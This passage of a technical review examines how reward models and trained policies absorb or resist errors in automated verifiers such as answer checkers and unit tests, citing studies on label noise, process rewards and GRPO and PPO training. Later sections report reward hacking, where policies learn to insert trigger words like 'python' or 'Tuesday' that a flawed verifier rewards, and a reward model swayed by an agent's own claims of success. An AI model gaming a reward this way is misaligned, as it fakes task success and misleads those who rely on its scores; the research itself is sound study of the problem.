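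Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the correlation between similarity and the student's gain was −0.85, meaning students gained more from supervisors that were less like them. Much of this correlation came from differences in accuracy between the two models. After controlling for those differences, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity explained about 12% of the remaining variation in gain. Goel and colleagues point out that they have not shown that similarity causes the difference in gain.

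There was also evidence that the students learned new things from the supervisor. They correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, though some of this could again be variation between training runs. Average accuracy was 79.2% for the supervisors, 82.5% for the students and 86.3% for the ceiling models, so the students recovered about 46% of the gap. The students relied on their initial tendencies more on new questions than on training questions, as expected if they had memorized some of the labels.

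When the supervisor is a verifier program, how easily the student can imitate an error probably matters more than how similar the two are. A program makes very different mistakes from a language model, so by this measure an estimator should gain a lot from the program's labels. But the experiment with the longest questions suggests otherwise, because students quickly learned to get exactly those questions wrong, which no language model would naturally do.

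### Later results for reward models

Reward models have sometimes done far better than in the original study. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained them on six public collections of preferences, using two families of openly available models. The accuracies below are averages over the six collections, with each model tested on the same collection it was trained on:

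| Supervisor and student | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Share of the average gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters | 77.3% | 79.9% | 80.4% | 84% |
| Qwen, 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters | 78.8% | 78.6% | 80.1% | −16% |

The student beat its supervisor in nine of the twelve cases, so the low figure for ChatGPT's reward models is not typical of all reward models. The high figure for Llama is not typical either. The share of the gap recovered on a single collection means little when the gap is small. In one case the ceiling was only 0.08 percentage points above the supervisor, about one test pair in 1,222, and the student recovered 1,000% of the gap.

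The confidence loss was less useful here than on the language questions. Students trained with it did worse than their supervisors in five of the twelve cases, compared with three for ordinary training.

Le and colleagues also tested each student on the other collections of the same type (helpfulness or harmlessness). Students trained in the ordinary way averaged 1.0 percentage point below the ceiling on their own collection and 6.4 points below it on unfamiliar ones. A large model trained on correct labels from the original collection was 5.2 points below the ceiling on the unfamiliar ones, so the change of data accounted for most of the 6.4-point gap and the weak labels for only 1.2 points. This supports the third position's claim that estimators make errors of their own on unfamiliar outputs.

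A penalty that kept the student's internal states close to those of the pretrained model helped in most cases. With this penalty, no student did worse than its supervisor on its own collection. Training on weak labels can evidently damage something useful that the student gained from pretraining.

### Whether the student already knew the answers

A student model can easily outperform its supervisor if its pretraining data contained the right answers, because the labels then only have to indicate which task to perform. Burns and colleagues call this *pretraining leakage* and accept that it may make their results too optimistic. On many of their language tasks, the largest models did about as well when prompted with five correctly labeled examples as they did after fine-tuning, so they had already learned what they needed during pretraining.

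*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* tested the objection with image classifiers. The supervisor was AlexNet, which had an accuracy of 56.6%. The students were linear classifiers that used features from DINO networks, which had been pretrained on images without labels. One student reached 60.7% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 63.7% when trained on correct labels. The other reached 64.2% and 74.9%. The students therefore recovered 58% and 42% of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and their own accuracy with correct labels.

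This shows that a student can correct its supervisor without having seen the answers. But the student still had a good representation of the truth, because DINO's features already separated the classes well enough for a linear classifier. The objection is therefore right on its main point, since these experiments show that students can correct a supervisor when they already represent the truth well, not that networks resist errors in general.

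The chess results suggest that fine-tuning can fail to help, or even do harm, when the student knows less. Even with correct labels, students trained only on easy puzzles did no better on the hardest ones than the same models without fine-tuning. Some students with very weak supervisors solved fewer puzzles than they would have without fine-tuning, so the supervisors' errors had replaced some of what they knew.

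This makes problem difficulty important for a value estimator. Suppose a checker rejects every answer that ends in a period, and half of all answers are right. On easy problems, the estimator can distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and the period is an exception to a rule it has already learned. On problems too hard for it, the estimator can't make that distinction but can still detect the period. Its best predictions are then 0 for answers with a period and 0.5 for the rest, so the checker's error is all it has learned about correctness.

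Two other differences suggest that these experiments underestimate how much an estimator would copy from a program. Burns and colleagues note that their student models had little exposure to small models' mistakes, whereas future models may be very good at predicting human mistakes, as the human simulator does. Language models have also read a great deal of code, so they may already be familiar with how answer checkers typically behave.

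On the language and reward-modeling tasks, the supervisor's labels also differed from a verifier's because they were probabilities, so a wrong label could still reflect uncertainty. If a student predicts 0.95 for a right answer, a supervisor's score of 0.4 pushes that prediction down only 58% as hard as a verifier's 0 would.

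## Reward models trained on answer checks and unit tests

When a program mislabels an answer, the label is still a 0 or a 1, with nothing to indicate uncertainty. Researchers have trained many reward models on labels from programs, mostly final-answer checks and unit tests. Few of these researchers set out to measure how the models learn the verifier's errors, so most of the evidence comes from comparisons they made for other reasons.

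### Right answers and sound steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind paper, uses the same grade-school problems as Cobbe and colleagues. Every answer is a whole number, so an exact text match can check it and formatting hardly matters. If the aim is a sound solution, the check still makes one kind of error, which is to accept solutions that reach the right number through faulty reasoning.

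They trained two reward models from a language model with 70 billion parameters. The *outcome* model learned to predict, after each step, whether the solution's final answer would match the reference. The *process* model learned from solutions in which people had marked the first step with a major mistake. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect.

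On 913 steps from 162 held-out solutions, the outcome model agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with final-answer labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is simpler for the model than working out the final answer and comparing. The checker compares each final answer with a reference answer, which the reward model never receives. Without the reference, judging whether every step is sound is easier than applying the checker's rule, and it predicts nearly the same labels because a faulty step in these problems rarely leads to the right number.

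This is the clearest case of an estimator replacing a verifier's rule with a simpler one, and smoothing can explain it. If the network groups solutions by whether their steps are sound, most solutions in the faulty group are labeled 0. The best prediction for the whole group is therefore low, including for the few solutions that reach the right answer.

But the gap between 85% and 77% exaggerates the effect. When a solution starts well and goes wrong later, human labelers mark its early steps correct, but those steps get an outcome label of 0, and nothing in them reveals the later mistake. Many solutions were probably like this, because the researchers chose problems on which the policy's most common answer was wrong.

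The comparison is fairer at the last step, where the two labels differ only when the answer is right and the reasoning is wrong. The outcome model still agreed more with the human labels than with the answer-based ones, so it rejected more of these solutions than it accepted. But there can have been only a few such solutions, and in a set of 162, each one changes the agreement rate by 0.6 percentage points.

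Uesato and colleagues found similar evidence in a larger test. They sampled 96 solutions per problem, chose a final answer, and then picked one of the solutions that gave it. When they chose the most common answer and picked a solution at random, 11.4% of the solutions with right answers contained a faulty step. When they used the outcome model's scores for both choices, 4.4% did, compared with 3.5% for the process model. An exact copy of the answer check would score all solutions with right answers equally, so it could not have helped to choose among them. The raters often disagreed, and the figures could range from 4.8% to 18.0% without the outcome model and from 0.6% to 8.3% with it. Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may be specific to subjects where bad reasoning seldom produces a right answer.

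### When wrong reasoning gets a passing label

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison at OpenAI on MATH, a harder collection of problems. Their largest process model chose a right answer for 78.2% of the test problems, well ahead of the outcome model. But the two had trained on different solutions, so the researchers ran a controlled experiment with smaller models. They took up to 200 solutions per problem and labeled the same solutions in three ways:

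- the large process model judged each step
- the large process model judged the whole solution
- a program checked the final answer

Step labels worked best. With whole-solution labels, the reward model was noticeably better when the labels came from the large process model than when they came from the answer check. Lightman and colleagues attribute this difference to the answer check accepting solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning.

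The experiment doesn't show whether the reward model learned the checker's tolerance for bad reasoning. Each reward model picked one solution from as many as 500, and the researchers graded the choice by its final answer, which is the same standard the check uses. An exact copy of the check would have picked a right answer whenever there was one, but the model trained on the check picked right answers less often than a model trained on other labels. The false positives seem to have made the check harder to predict. Another possible reason for the worse result is that a network's judgments are easier for another network to imitate than a program's.

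On recent exam problems, the large outcome model also showed signs of making errors of its own. It chose the right answer for 31 of 45 calculus problems, while the most common answer was right for 36. It also did worse than the most common answer in chemistry and physics, but much better on competition mathematics. The process model beat the most common answer in all four subjects.

### Step labels computed from final answers

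Paying people to label steps is expensive, so engineers often use a program instead. A model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the program checks the final answers. *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats the number of successes in k completions as a draw from a binomial distribution, where p is the true chance of success from that step. The share of successes equals p on average, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/k), which is 0.18 for eight completions and p = 0.5.

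More completions would reduce this random error, but a systematic error would remain because p measures whether the model can still reach the right answer, not whether the step is correct.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, used eight completions per step for the Qwen models and labeled a step correct if any completion succeeded. If the model generating the completions recovers from a mistake one time in five, at least one of the eight succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, so the faulty step usually gets a passing label. A sound step gets a failing label 43% of the time if the model finishes the problem correctly from there only one time in ten.

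They compared reward models trained on these labels, on a language model's judgments of the same solutions, and on an existing set of human labels:

| Source of step labels | Training examples | Locating the first mistake (F1) | Right answers when choosing among eight solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers of eight completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model's judgment | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
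| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The models rank in opposite orders on the two measures. The model trained on final outcomes was the best at choosing right answers and the worst at finding mistakes. The differences in the last column are small, but we would expect this pattern if each model had learned the labels it was trained on.

More direct evidence comes from 521 test solutions that have a right answer but a faulty step. Zhang and colleagues tested two models that started from the same 7-billion-parameter network. The model trained on a public set of completion-based labels located the mistake in 19 of these solutions, and the model trained on human labels located it in 174. The first model was poor at finding mistakes in general, but it did even worse when the answer was right. On MATH problems, it located 18.9% of all mistakes but only 9.6% of those in solutions with right answers.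 The model trained on human labels located 48.0% and 50.0%, respectively. This looks like a learned verifier bias, since only the model whose labels came from answers did worse on solutions with right answers.

The model trained on the 860,000 completion-based examples also seems to have learned the labels' opposite error, which is marking correct work as wrong. On olympiad problems, it accepted only 41.3% of fully correct solutions. When trained on the language model's labels for the same training solutions, it accepted 97.1%.

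These errors are more rule-like than arbitrary. A network can estimate how hard the rest of the problem is and whether a mistake affects the answer, though no short program predicts whether a model will recover from the mistake. At the last step, the network only has to judge whether the answer is right. Zhang and colleagues found that four public reward models that score steps gave the final step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions, which suggests that these models judge largely by the answer.

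The labeling rule may partly explain why these models learned the bias when the DeepMind outcome model mostly did not. If a solution has a one-in-five chance of recovering from a faulty step, the step's average label is 0.2 when each label records a single outcome, as at DeepMind, but 0.83 when one success in eight is enough. A smoothing estimator would reject the step in the first case and accept it in the second. The rule can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues also trained a model on the share of successful completions, which would average 0.2 for this step. In their first experiments, that model had the same F1, 40.2, as the one trained on the one-in-eight rule.

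Problem difficulty probably matters too. Zhang and colleagues found that solutions with right answers but faulty steps became more common as problems got harder, so sound steps predict the verifier's label less well on hard problems than on grade-school ones. Even so, a 72-billion-parameter outcome model from the Qwen team located mistakes better than six of seven public reward models built to score steps, though it was far larger than any of them. This fits the DeepMind finding that training on whole solutions can teach a model something about their steps.

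Zhang and colleagues corrected the labels by keeping only the solutions for which the completions and the language model agreed on where the mistake was, which removed about 60% of the data. A reward model trained on the remaining data found mistakes much better than one trained on all the completion-based labels, and about as well as one trained on all the language model's judgments. Such filtering removes errors that only one of the two labelers makes, but not errors they share.

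### Rules that a program can check in one line

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on 160 requests, each with an added constraint that is clearly either met or not, such as answering without the letter u. Each request came with four responses, only one of which met the constraint, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. A short program identified that response, and people checked that meeting the constraint did not make it worse in other ways.

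Among the 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list, scores ranged from 35.0% to 66.3%, and 14 models scored below 50%. The best, a discriminative model with 8 billion parameters, scored 98.4% on a different test, which involved distinguishing a good answer from off-topic ones. Part of the difficulty may be that language models read tokens instead of letters, so detecting a "u" is harder for them than for a program.

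*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) is a later and harder test in which models rank several responses by how well they follow an instruction with multiple constraints. It scores the rankings with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for a random one. Five discriminative reward models scored between 0.040 and 0.133. The highest score came from the 8-billion-parameter model that had also led on the letter-u test. Ignoring ties, 0.133 means ordering about 57% of pairs correctly. Gemini 3 Flash, a general language model, scored 0.513 by comparing the responses in pairs.

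General models did better when they had a list of the constraints and checked each one separately. With this method, the best of them, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.609, compared with 0.755 for people. The models were generally more reliable on numbers and formats than on style. Taking the majority verdict from seven runs of one model raised its score from 0.422 to 0.484, and two more runs did not help. Most of its errors were therefore consistent across runs, much like a deterministic verifier's.

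It is more practical for engineers to keep the checking program than to replace it with a learned model. *VerIF* (2025) reports that code was more accurate than a language model at checking constraints on length, format and keywords, while the language model was better at judging style and content.

These tests show that reward models often do not apply simple rules. In many of the test cases, a program's verdicts were the standard. The models had not trained on labels for these particular rules, so the tests do not show that they are unable to learn them.

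In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained and tested reward models on the same rule. The task was to recognize a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network of points that visits each point once and returns to the start. Each training example paired a valid route with an invalid one that listed the same points in another order. A program can check a route by looking up whether each connection exists in the network. Reward models with a billion parameters ranked 98.0% or 99.3% of new pairs correctly, depending on their design.

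So a discriminative model can come very close to a program's rule when every label follows that rule. But ranking pairs is easier than reproducing each verdict. A model that only roughly counted the missing connections could rank most pairs correctly and still give some invalid routes a high score.

### How a reward model's design affects what carries over

The two designs that Razin and colleagues compared can use the same language model, data and loss. An *explicit* reward model converts the network's internal representation h of a prompt and response into a score:

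r = u · h,

where u is a list of learned weights. An *implicit* reward model uses the probability that the language model gives to the response y for the prompt x, compared with its probability before training:

r = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model can learn to recognize correct responses without learning to write them. This contradicts one proposed explanation for why implicit models tend to do worse on new data, which is that they have to learn both. An implicit model can score every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one without making any correct response more than e^(δ/β) times as probable as it was before training. If δ = β, a correct response with a probability of one in a billion can stay below three in a billion. In the experiment with routes, the implicit model had the higher accuracy of the two but produced no valid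 routes.

The paper's explanation is that implicit models rely more on the particular tokens in a response. If training changes only u in an explicit model, a training step on a better response with representation h₊ and a worse one with h₋ moves u in the direction of h₊ − h₋. The score of any other response with representation h then changes in proportion to h · (h₊ − h₋), so the scores of two responses with similar representations rise or fall together even if the responses share no words. In an implicit model, raising the score of one response can leave the score of a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it.

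Razin and colleagues compared explicit and implicit reward models, using six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters trained on general preference data. The explicit models were more accurate when the test responses were paraphrased or translated, but the implicit models did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

Nobody has run this comparison with a verifier's errors, but it suggests that a reward model's design affects which errors spread. If a checker rejects "180 minutes" because the reference is "3 hours", an explicit model that represents the two answers similarly will tend to score them alike, which makes it less likely to learn the error. If the checker is wrong about an idea that can be worded in many ways, the same similarity will spread the error to every wording. An implicit model should be more likely to tie an error to the exact tokens in its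 training data.

### Predicting unit tests without running them

Software gives the hardest test of exactness, because the outcome of a unit test depends on what the code does when it runs. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model to predict whether a coding agent's attempt at a software issue was correct. The model reads the issue, the agent's actions and comments, and the final patch (the change to the code), then assigns probabilities to "yes" and "no". It produces a word but writes no reasoning first, so it works like a discriminative model. Razin and colleagues found that models of this kind behave like explicit reward models.

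The reward model's accuracy was 71.82%. The agent solved 34.4% of issues with a single attempt, so always predicting failure would be right for about 66% of such attempts. When the reward model selected from 26 attempts per issue, it picked a correct one for 42.8% of issues. An exact copy of the tests would have reached 64.4%, the share of issues with at least one correct attempt. The reward model therefore achieved a little over a quarter of the possible improvement over a single attempt.

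The tests run only the patch, so the agent's comments cannot affect the result. Yet when Jain and colleagues trained a model on patches alone, its accuracy fell to 68.01% and its success rate in choosing attempts fell to 37.6%. They also examined one incorrect attempt that the full model accepted, and found that the model's attention was highest on passages where the agent said its fix worked.

A model that relies on such announcements makes errors that the tests never make, as the third position predicts. But the record of an attempt also contains useful evidence, such as the output of commands the agent ran, so relying on the record isn't always a mistake. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) similarly warns that estimators that don't run code can respond to style instead of function.

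Combining the model's scores with newly generated tests raised the success rate to 51%, from 43.7% with the tests alone, so the two methods must have made partly different errors. For a few issues, up to 10% of the generated tests passed wrong patches and failed right ones.

Shum and colleagues trained a larger model on up to 100,000 attempts labeled by unit tests. Its scores were well *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that about 70% of the attempts it scored near 0.7 succeeded. On one agent's attempts, the average gap between score and success rate was 0.051, compared with 0.481 for an earlier version trained on only 500 attempts. Yet the final model scored a successful attempt above a failed one only 78% of the time. Smoothing produces this combination of good calibration and imperfect separation.

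Even the 78% partly reflects how hard each issue is, as with Li and colleagues' critic. An older reward model in the same study reached 77.6% on this measure, but when it chose among 32 attempts at the same issue, it succeeded on 51.2% of issues, no better than the 51.6% for a single attempt. Its input limit may have contributed to this result. Earlier models usually had a limit of 32,000 tokens, which was too short for most attempts in another of the study's tests.

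The training labels also contained errors. Shum and colleagues note that tests taken from public repositories are often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the issue. A reward model that does not see the tests can hardly predict these errors, so the best it can do is lower its scores for the affected kinds of issue. The study did not measure whether the model does this.

The table below lists what the reward models learned. It omits *RewardBench 2* and *IF-RewardBench* because they tested existing models without training them on a program's labels for the rules in question.

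| Study | Source of training labels | Errors in the labels | What the reward model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Exact match with the reference answer | Accepts the rare faulty solution with a right answer | Mostly whether the steps were sound |
| Lightman and colleagues | Final-answer check on harder problems | Accepts faulty solutions with right answers | A poorer prediction of the check than other labels gave; copying of the errors not shown |
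| Zhang and colleagues | Final answers of several completions from each step | Passes mistakes the model can recover from; fails sound steps in hard problems | Errors in both directions |
| Razin and colleagues | Validity of a route, which a short program can check | None | The rule, almost exactly when ranking pairs |
| Jain and colleagues | Correctness of coding attempts | Not measured | Signs of success in the patch and in the agent's own account |
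| Shum and colleagues | Unit tests, some too specific or irrelevant | Close to arbitrary for a model that cannot see the tests | Accurate average success rates, with imperfect separation of individual attempts |

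## Training a policy on the verifier itself or on a learned estimate of it

When training a policy, a reward model can replace the verifier as the source of reward. A critic normally leaves the verifier's reward in place and supplies only a *baseline*, which is the reward expected from the policy at that point. Smoothing therefore protects the policy from the verifier's arbitrary errors when a reward model supplies the reward, but not when a critic supplies the baseline.

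### The estimator as reward and as baseline

Training raises or lowers the probability of an output in proportion to its *advantage*, the reward minus the baseline. Take version C of the running example, in which the verifier reverses its score for a randomly drawn one in twenty of all answers, and a problem that the policy solves half the time. The verifier accepts 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05, or half, of the policy's answers, so the baseline is 0.5. The advantages are then:

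| Source of the reward | Right answer, verifier accepts | Right answer, verifier rejects | Wrong answer, verifier accepts | Wrong answer, verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, with a critic as baseline | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Smoothing reward model | +0.45 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −0.45 |

When the verifier supplies the reward, a wrong answer on the list gets the same advantage as a right one. The critic estimates only the average reward, and subtracting that average does not change which answers score above it. If the reward model supplies the reward instead, the same wrong answer scores 0.05, like every other wrong answer, and gains no advantage.

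More generally, a baseline b(s) that depends only on the text so far, s, cannot change the expected direction of training. If the policy gives the next token a the probability π(a | s), the baseline's expected contribution to the gradient is proportional to

b(s) Σ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = b(s) ∇ Σ π(a | s) = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. A better baseline only makes the gradient less noisy. For the same reason, a critic's own errors do not mislead the policy on average. A reward model's own errors do, as the gold reward model experiments showed. And if the verifier's errors follow a rule that the reward model has learned, as in version A, they reach the policy from either source.

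Many critics do more than supply a baseline. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the usual training method with a critic, often computes the advantage by a formula that Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *VRPO*, write as

A_t = δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …, where δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t).

Here V is the critic's prediction, r_t is the reward at token t, and γ and λ are settings between 0 and 1. When both are 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the final reward minus V(s_t), so the critic serves only as a baseline. When λ is smaller, the verifier's reward reaches a token j places before the end with weight λ^j, and the critic's predictions supply the rest of the estimate. Suppose a smoothing critic predicts 0.05 throughout the last part of a wrong answer, which the verifier then accepts. With λ = 0.95, the advantage is 0.95 at the last token, 0.34 at the token 20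 places earlier, and 0.006 at the token 100 places earlier. The critic has therefore filtered the verifier's error out of most of the answer.

Zhu and colleagues argue that engineers should exploit this, and they changed the critic's structure and training so that it would retain less irrelevant detail from noisy rewards. In a dialogue task with a learned reward model, their policy finished with an average score of 83.80%, compared with 40.13% for ordinary PPO and 36.17% for a method without a critic. The other two policies had learned to write ever longer responses. However, a preference for length is a rule-like error, so we can infer little from this result about arbitrary errors.

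### Why an arbitrary error teaches little about the next prompt

In version C, the advantage of +0.5 makes one wrong answer to one problem more likely. Anything that carries over to other problems must come from features that this answer shares with other answers, such as a faulty method. But the verifier accepts other wrong answers with those features only one time in twenty. Their average advantage is

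0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × (−0.5) = −0.45,

which is exactly what the smoothing reward model gives each of them. Over many problems, then, training on a verifier with arbitrary errors pushes the policy in the same direction as training on the smoothed estimate, with more noise. The exception is a policy that returns to the same problem often enough to memorize the wrong answer.

A result by Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, makes this argument more precise for a verifier that never rejects a right answer. They divide outputs into correct ones (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected outputs (N). For each group, s is the gradient of the logarithm of the group's total probability, so it gives the direction in which the policy must change to produce that group more often. Let p be the share of outputs that the verifier accepts and q the share of those that are errors. If training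 follows the exact gradient of the verifier's reward, the log-odds of q change at the rate

p(1 − p)[(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q |s_H − s_G|²].

If the accepted errors are arbitrary and the policy cannot distinguish them from other wrong answers, any change to the policy multiplies the probabilities of H and N by the same factor, so s_H = s_N. The bracket becomes −(1 − q)|s_G − s_N|², which is never positive, and errors make up a shrinking share of what the verifier accepts. If the errors have a common feature that the policy can produce selectively, s_H differs from s_N and the share can grow. The last term in the bracket also increases with q, so growth in the share can cause further growth.

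### Random errors and the index J

Errors that a policy cannot predict affect it much as random noise would. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the effect of such noise on GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which has no critic. GRPO samples several answers to a problem, subtracts their mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation σ. The analysis depends on one number, Youden's index:

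J = P(accept | right) − P(accept | wrong).

In version C, J is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. Right and wrong answers have the same mean subtracted and the same divisor, so their average advantages differ by J/σ. If b is the probability of a wrong answer and η the learning rate, then

db/dt = −η (J/σ) b²(1 − b)².

Wrong answers die out when J is positive and take over when it is negative. When J is zero, the policy drifts. A positive J below 1 slows learning but does not change the outcome, and the slowdown is greatest near the end. Eventually, b falls in proportion to 1/t² if there are no false negatives, but only 1/t if there are, because σ then stops shrinking as the policy approaches perfection.

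Rad and colleagues confirmed the change of direction at J = 0 by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with added noise. But in runs of ordinary length, slower learning means a lower final score. Gupta and Joshi report that the model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. At J = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, so J alone does not determine the score.

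Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, ran a similar test with PPO. They set γ and λ to 1, so their critic was a pure baseline. They reversed the reward of all four sampled answers for a random share of the questions. With 40% of questions reversed, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from about 5% to 72.02% on 500 mathematics problems, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. With 50% reversed, training failed. These outcomes match the theory, since J is 0.2 at 40% and 0 at 50%. The reported 150 steps used at most 19,200 questions from a set of 57,000, so the policy had little opportunity to memorize the reversed ones.

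Another explanation, from Lv and colleagues, is that a wrong answer can still contain reasoning worth reinforcing. They rewarded a policy only for using any of 40 common reasoning phrases, without checking its answers, and it reached 70.21% before declining. But if the Qwen model can gain nearly as much without any check of its answers, we can learn little from the experiment about how well training tolerates errors when the policy has to learn something new.

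Gupta and Joshi report further reasons for doubt. Given the first 60% of each of the same 500 test problems, a related Qwen model reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, while a Llama model did so 3.8% of the time. Llama's training also collapsed with 30% of questions reversed, although J was 0.4.

### Errors that a policy can trigger

J assumes fixed error rates, but a policy can change them by changing what it writes. In version A, where a final period reverses the score, suppose the policy is right with probability a and adds a period with probability c, independently. Its expected reward is

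a(1 − c) + (1 − a)c.

Being right raises the reward when c is below one half, and adding a period raises it when a is below one half. A policy earns the maximum reward if it is always right and never adds a period, or if it is always wrong and always adds one. J starts at 0.9 and ends at 1 or −1, depending on whether the policy learns faster to be right or to add a period.

Egashira and colleagues ran the most thorough experiments so far on this kind of error. Their models had to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so the researchers could compute the correct reward for every output. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using four answers to each of 64 new problems per step. The figures below are accuracies on 500 new problems with one attempt at each.

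| Error inserted into the verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
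| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, though when the verifier rejected half of OLMo's correct answers, the model still fell well short of its result with a clean verifier. Systematic false negatives did little damage because the policy learned to avoid what triggered them. For example, when a verifier rejected everything written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese.

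False positives that followed a rule were far worse. With the 10% tolerance, the verifier was accepting almost every output, including wrong ones, by about step 50. Every answer in a group then got the same reward, so the policy had nothing to learn from and accuracy stopped rising. Halving the tolerance to cover only values on one side of the correct answer lowered the initial error rate but gave worse results, probably because it pushed the policy to over- or underestimate.

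The two keywords differ in the habits that accompany them. To produce "Certainly", the policy opened with that word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. To produce "python", it imitated code and invented the result. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger t:

C(t) = average of A\*(y) over the outputs y that contain t,

where A\* is the advantage under the correct verifier. In a group of four answers of which two are right, the right ones have an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1. If a phrase appeared in three right answers for every wrong one in such groups, its conditional advantage would be 0.5.

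To test the measure, they made each of 51 three-word phrases the trigger in a separate training run of OLMo. Four of them show the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Outputs containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

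Phrases that tend to accompany right answers become more frequent, and accuracy plateaus. A phrase that tends to accompany wrong answers causes collapse if it is common at the start, and usually fades if it is rare. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the error that made the other models collapse had no effect on it. OLMo3-32B, the largest model tested, behaved like the smaller ones.

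A policy is more likely to learn a rare trigger when it has no competing reward to pursue. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a 1-billion-parameter model that wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a reward for including a particular word. "Tuesday" appeared in only 0.16% of stories before training, but in 47.7% by step 100, and was still spreading. When the same model also had to satisfy writing constraints, a rewarded keyword spread most slowly if the constraints were moderately difficult, which left the model room to improve on them. Although "Tuesday" has nothing to do with forests, rewarding it is still a consistent rule because the word earns the reward in every story.

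### Errors close to arbitrary

In two of their experiments, Egashira and colleagues used false positives that a policy could hardly exploit. In one, the verifier accepted any output whose length fell within an interval. A policy has little control over the exact length of its outputs, and in most settings the verifier's false-positive rate stayed below 0.3 throughout training. Learning was delayed but did not stall. The false-positive rate rose to around 0.5 for wide intervals. Intervals near 300, the average output length under clean training, also did more harm.

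A length interval is a short rule, so a reward model might learn it fairly well, but for the policy it works almost like an arbitrary error. Millidge's simple and complex hacks differ in what a policy must do to carry them out. This experiment shows why that difference can affect the outcome more than how easily an estimator can represent the error.

In the other experiment, the keyword triggers worked only some of the time. When "python" earned a false reward 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. The Qwen run started to collapse but began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the policies did not exploit the word at all, and learning was close to ideal. Choosing a random half of the outputs containing "python" in advance and always falsely rewarding those would have had nearly the same effect, since the policy saw each problem only once.

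Gupta and Joshi attribute the result when the trigger works 50% of the time to a low conditional advantage. But the conditional advantage depends only on the correct rewards, so it is the same however often the trigger works. A simpler explanation is that a wrong output with the trigger word gets an average reward of 0.5, which is better than honest arithmetic only while the policy solves fewer than half the problems. When the trigger works 80% of the time, using the word is better until the policy solves 80% of the problems. Arbitrary exceptions to a rule-like error can therefore make the whole rule less rewarding to exploit.

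### Why published results seem to conflict

Some studies conclude that training tolerates imperfect verifiers, while others find that wrong labels are destructive. Gupta and Joshi's review resolves most of the conflict by separating errors a policy can exploit from errors it cannot. Of its 58 studies, 46 trained a policy, and 44 of those used a Qwen model, so the conclusion may not hold as well for other model families.

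The most relevant cases for arbitrary errors come from real verifiers. In Zhang's training runs on short Python tasks, weak test suites raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on held-out tasks hardly changed. The share of rewarded programs that were wrong did not grow over 800 steps. Weak suites fail differently on each task, so passing one with a wrong program teaches the policy nothing that would help it pass the next.

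Mistakes in an answer key can also do more harm. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments that replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Bridgewater (2026), a post on this work, explains that an earlier study had found much less damage because many labels in its data were correct, although all of them were supposed to be wrong.

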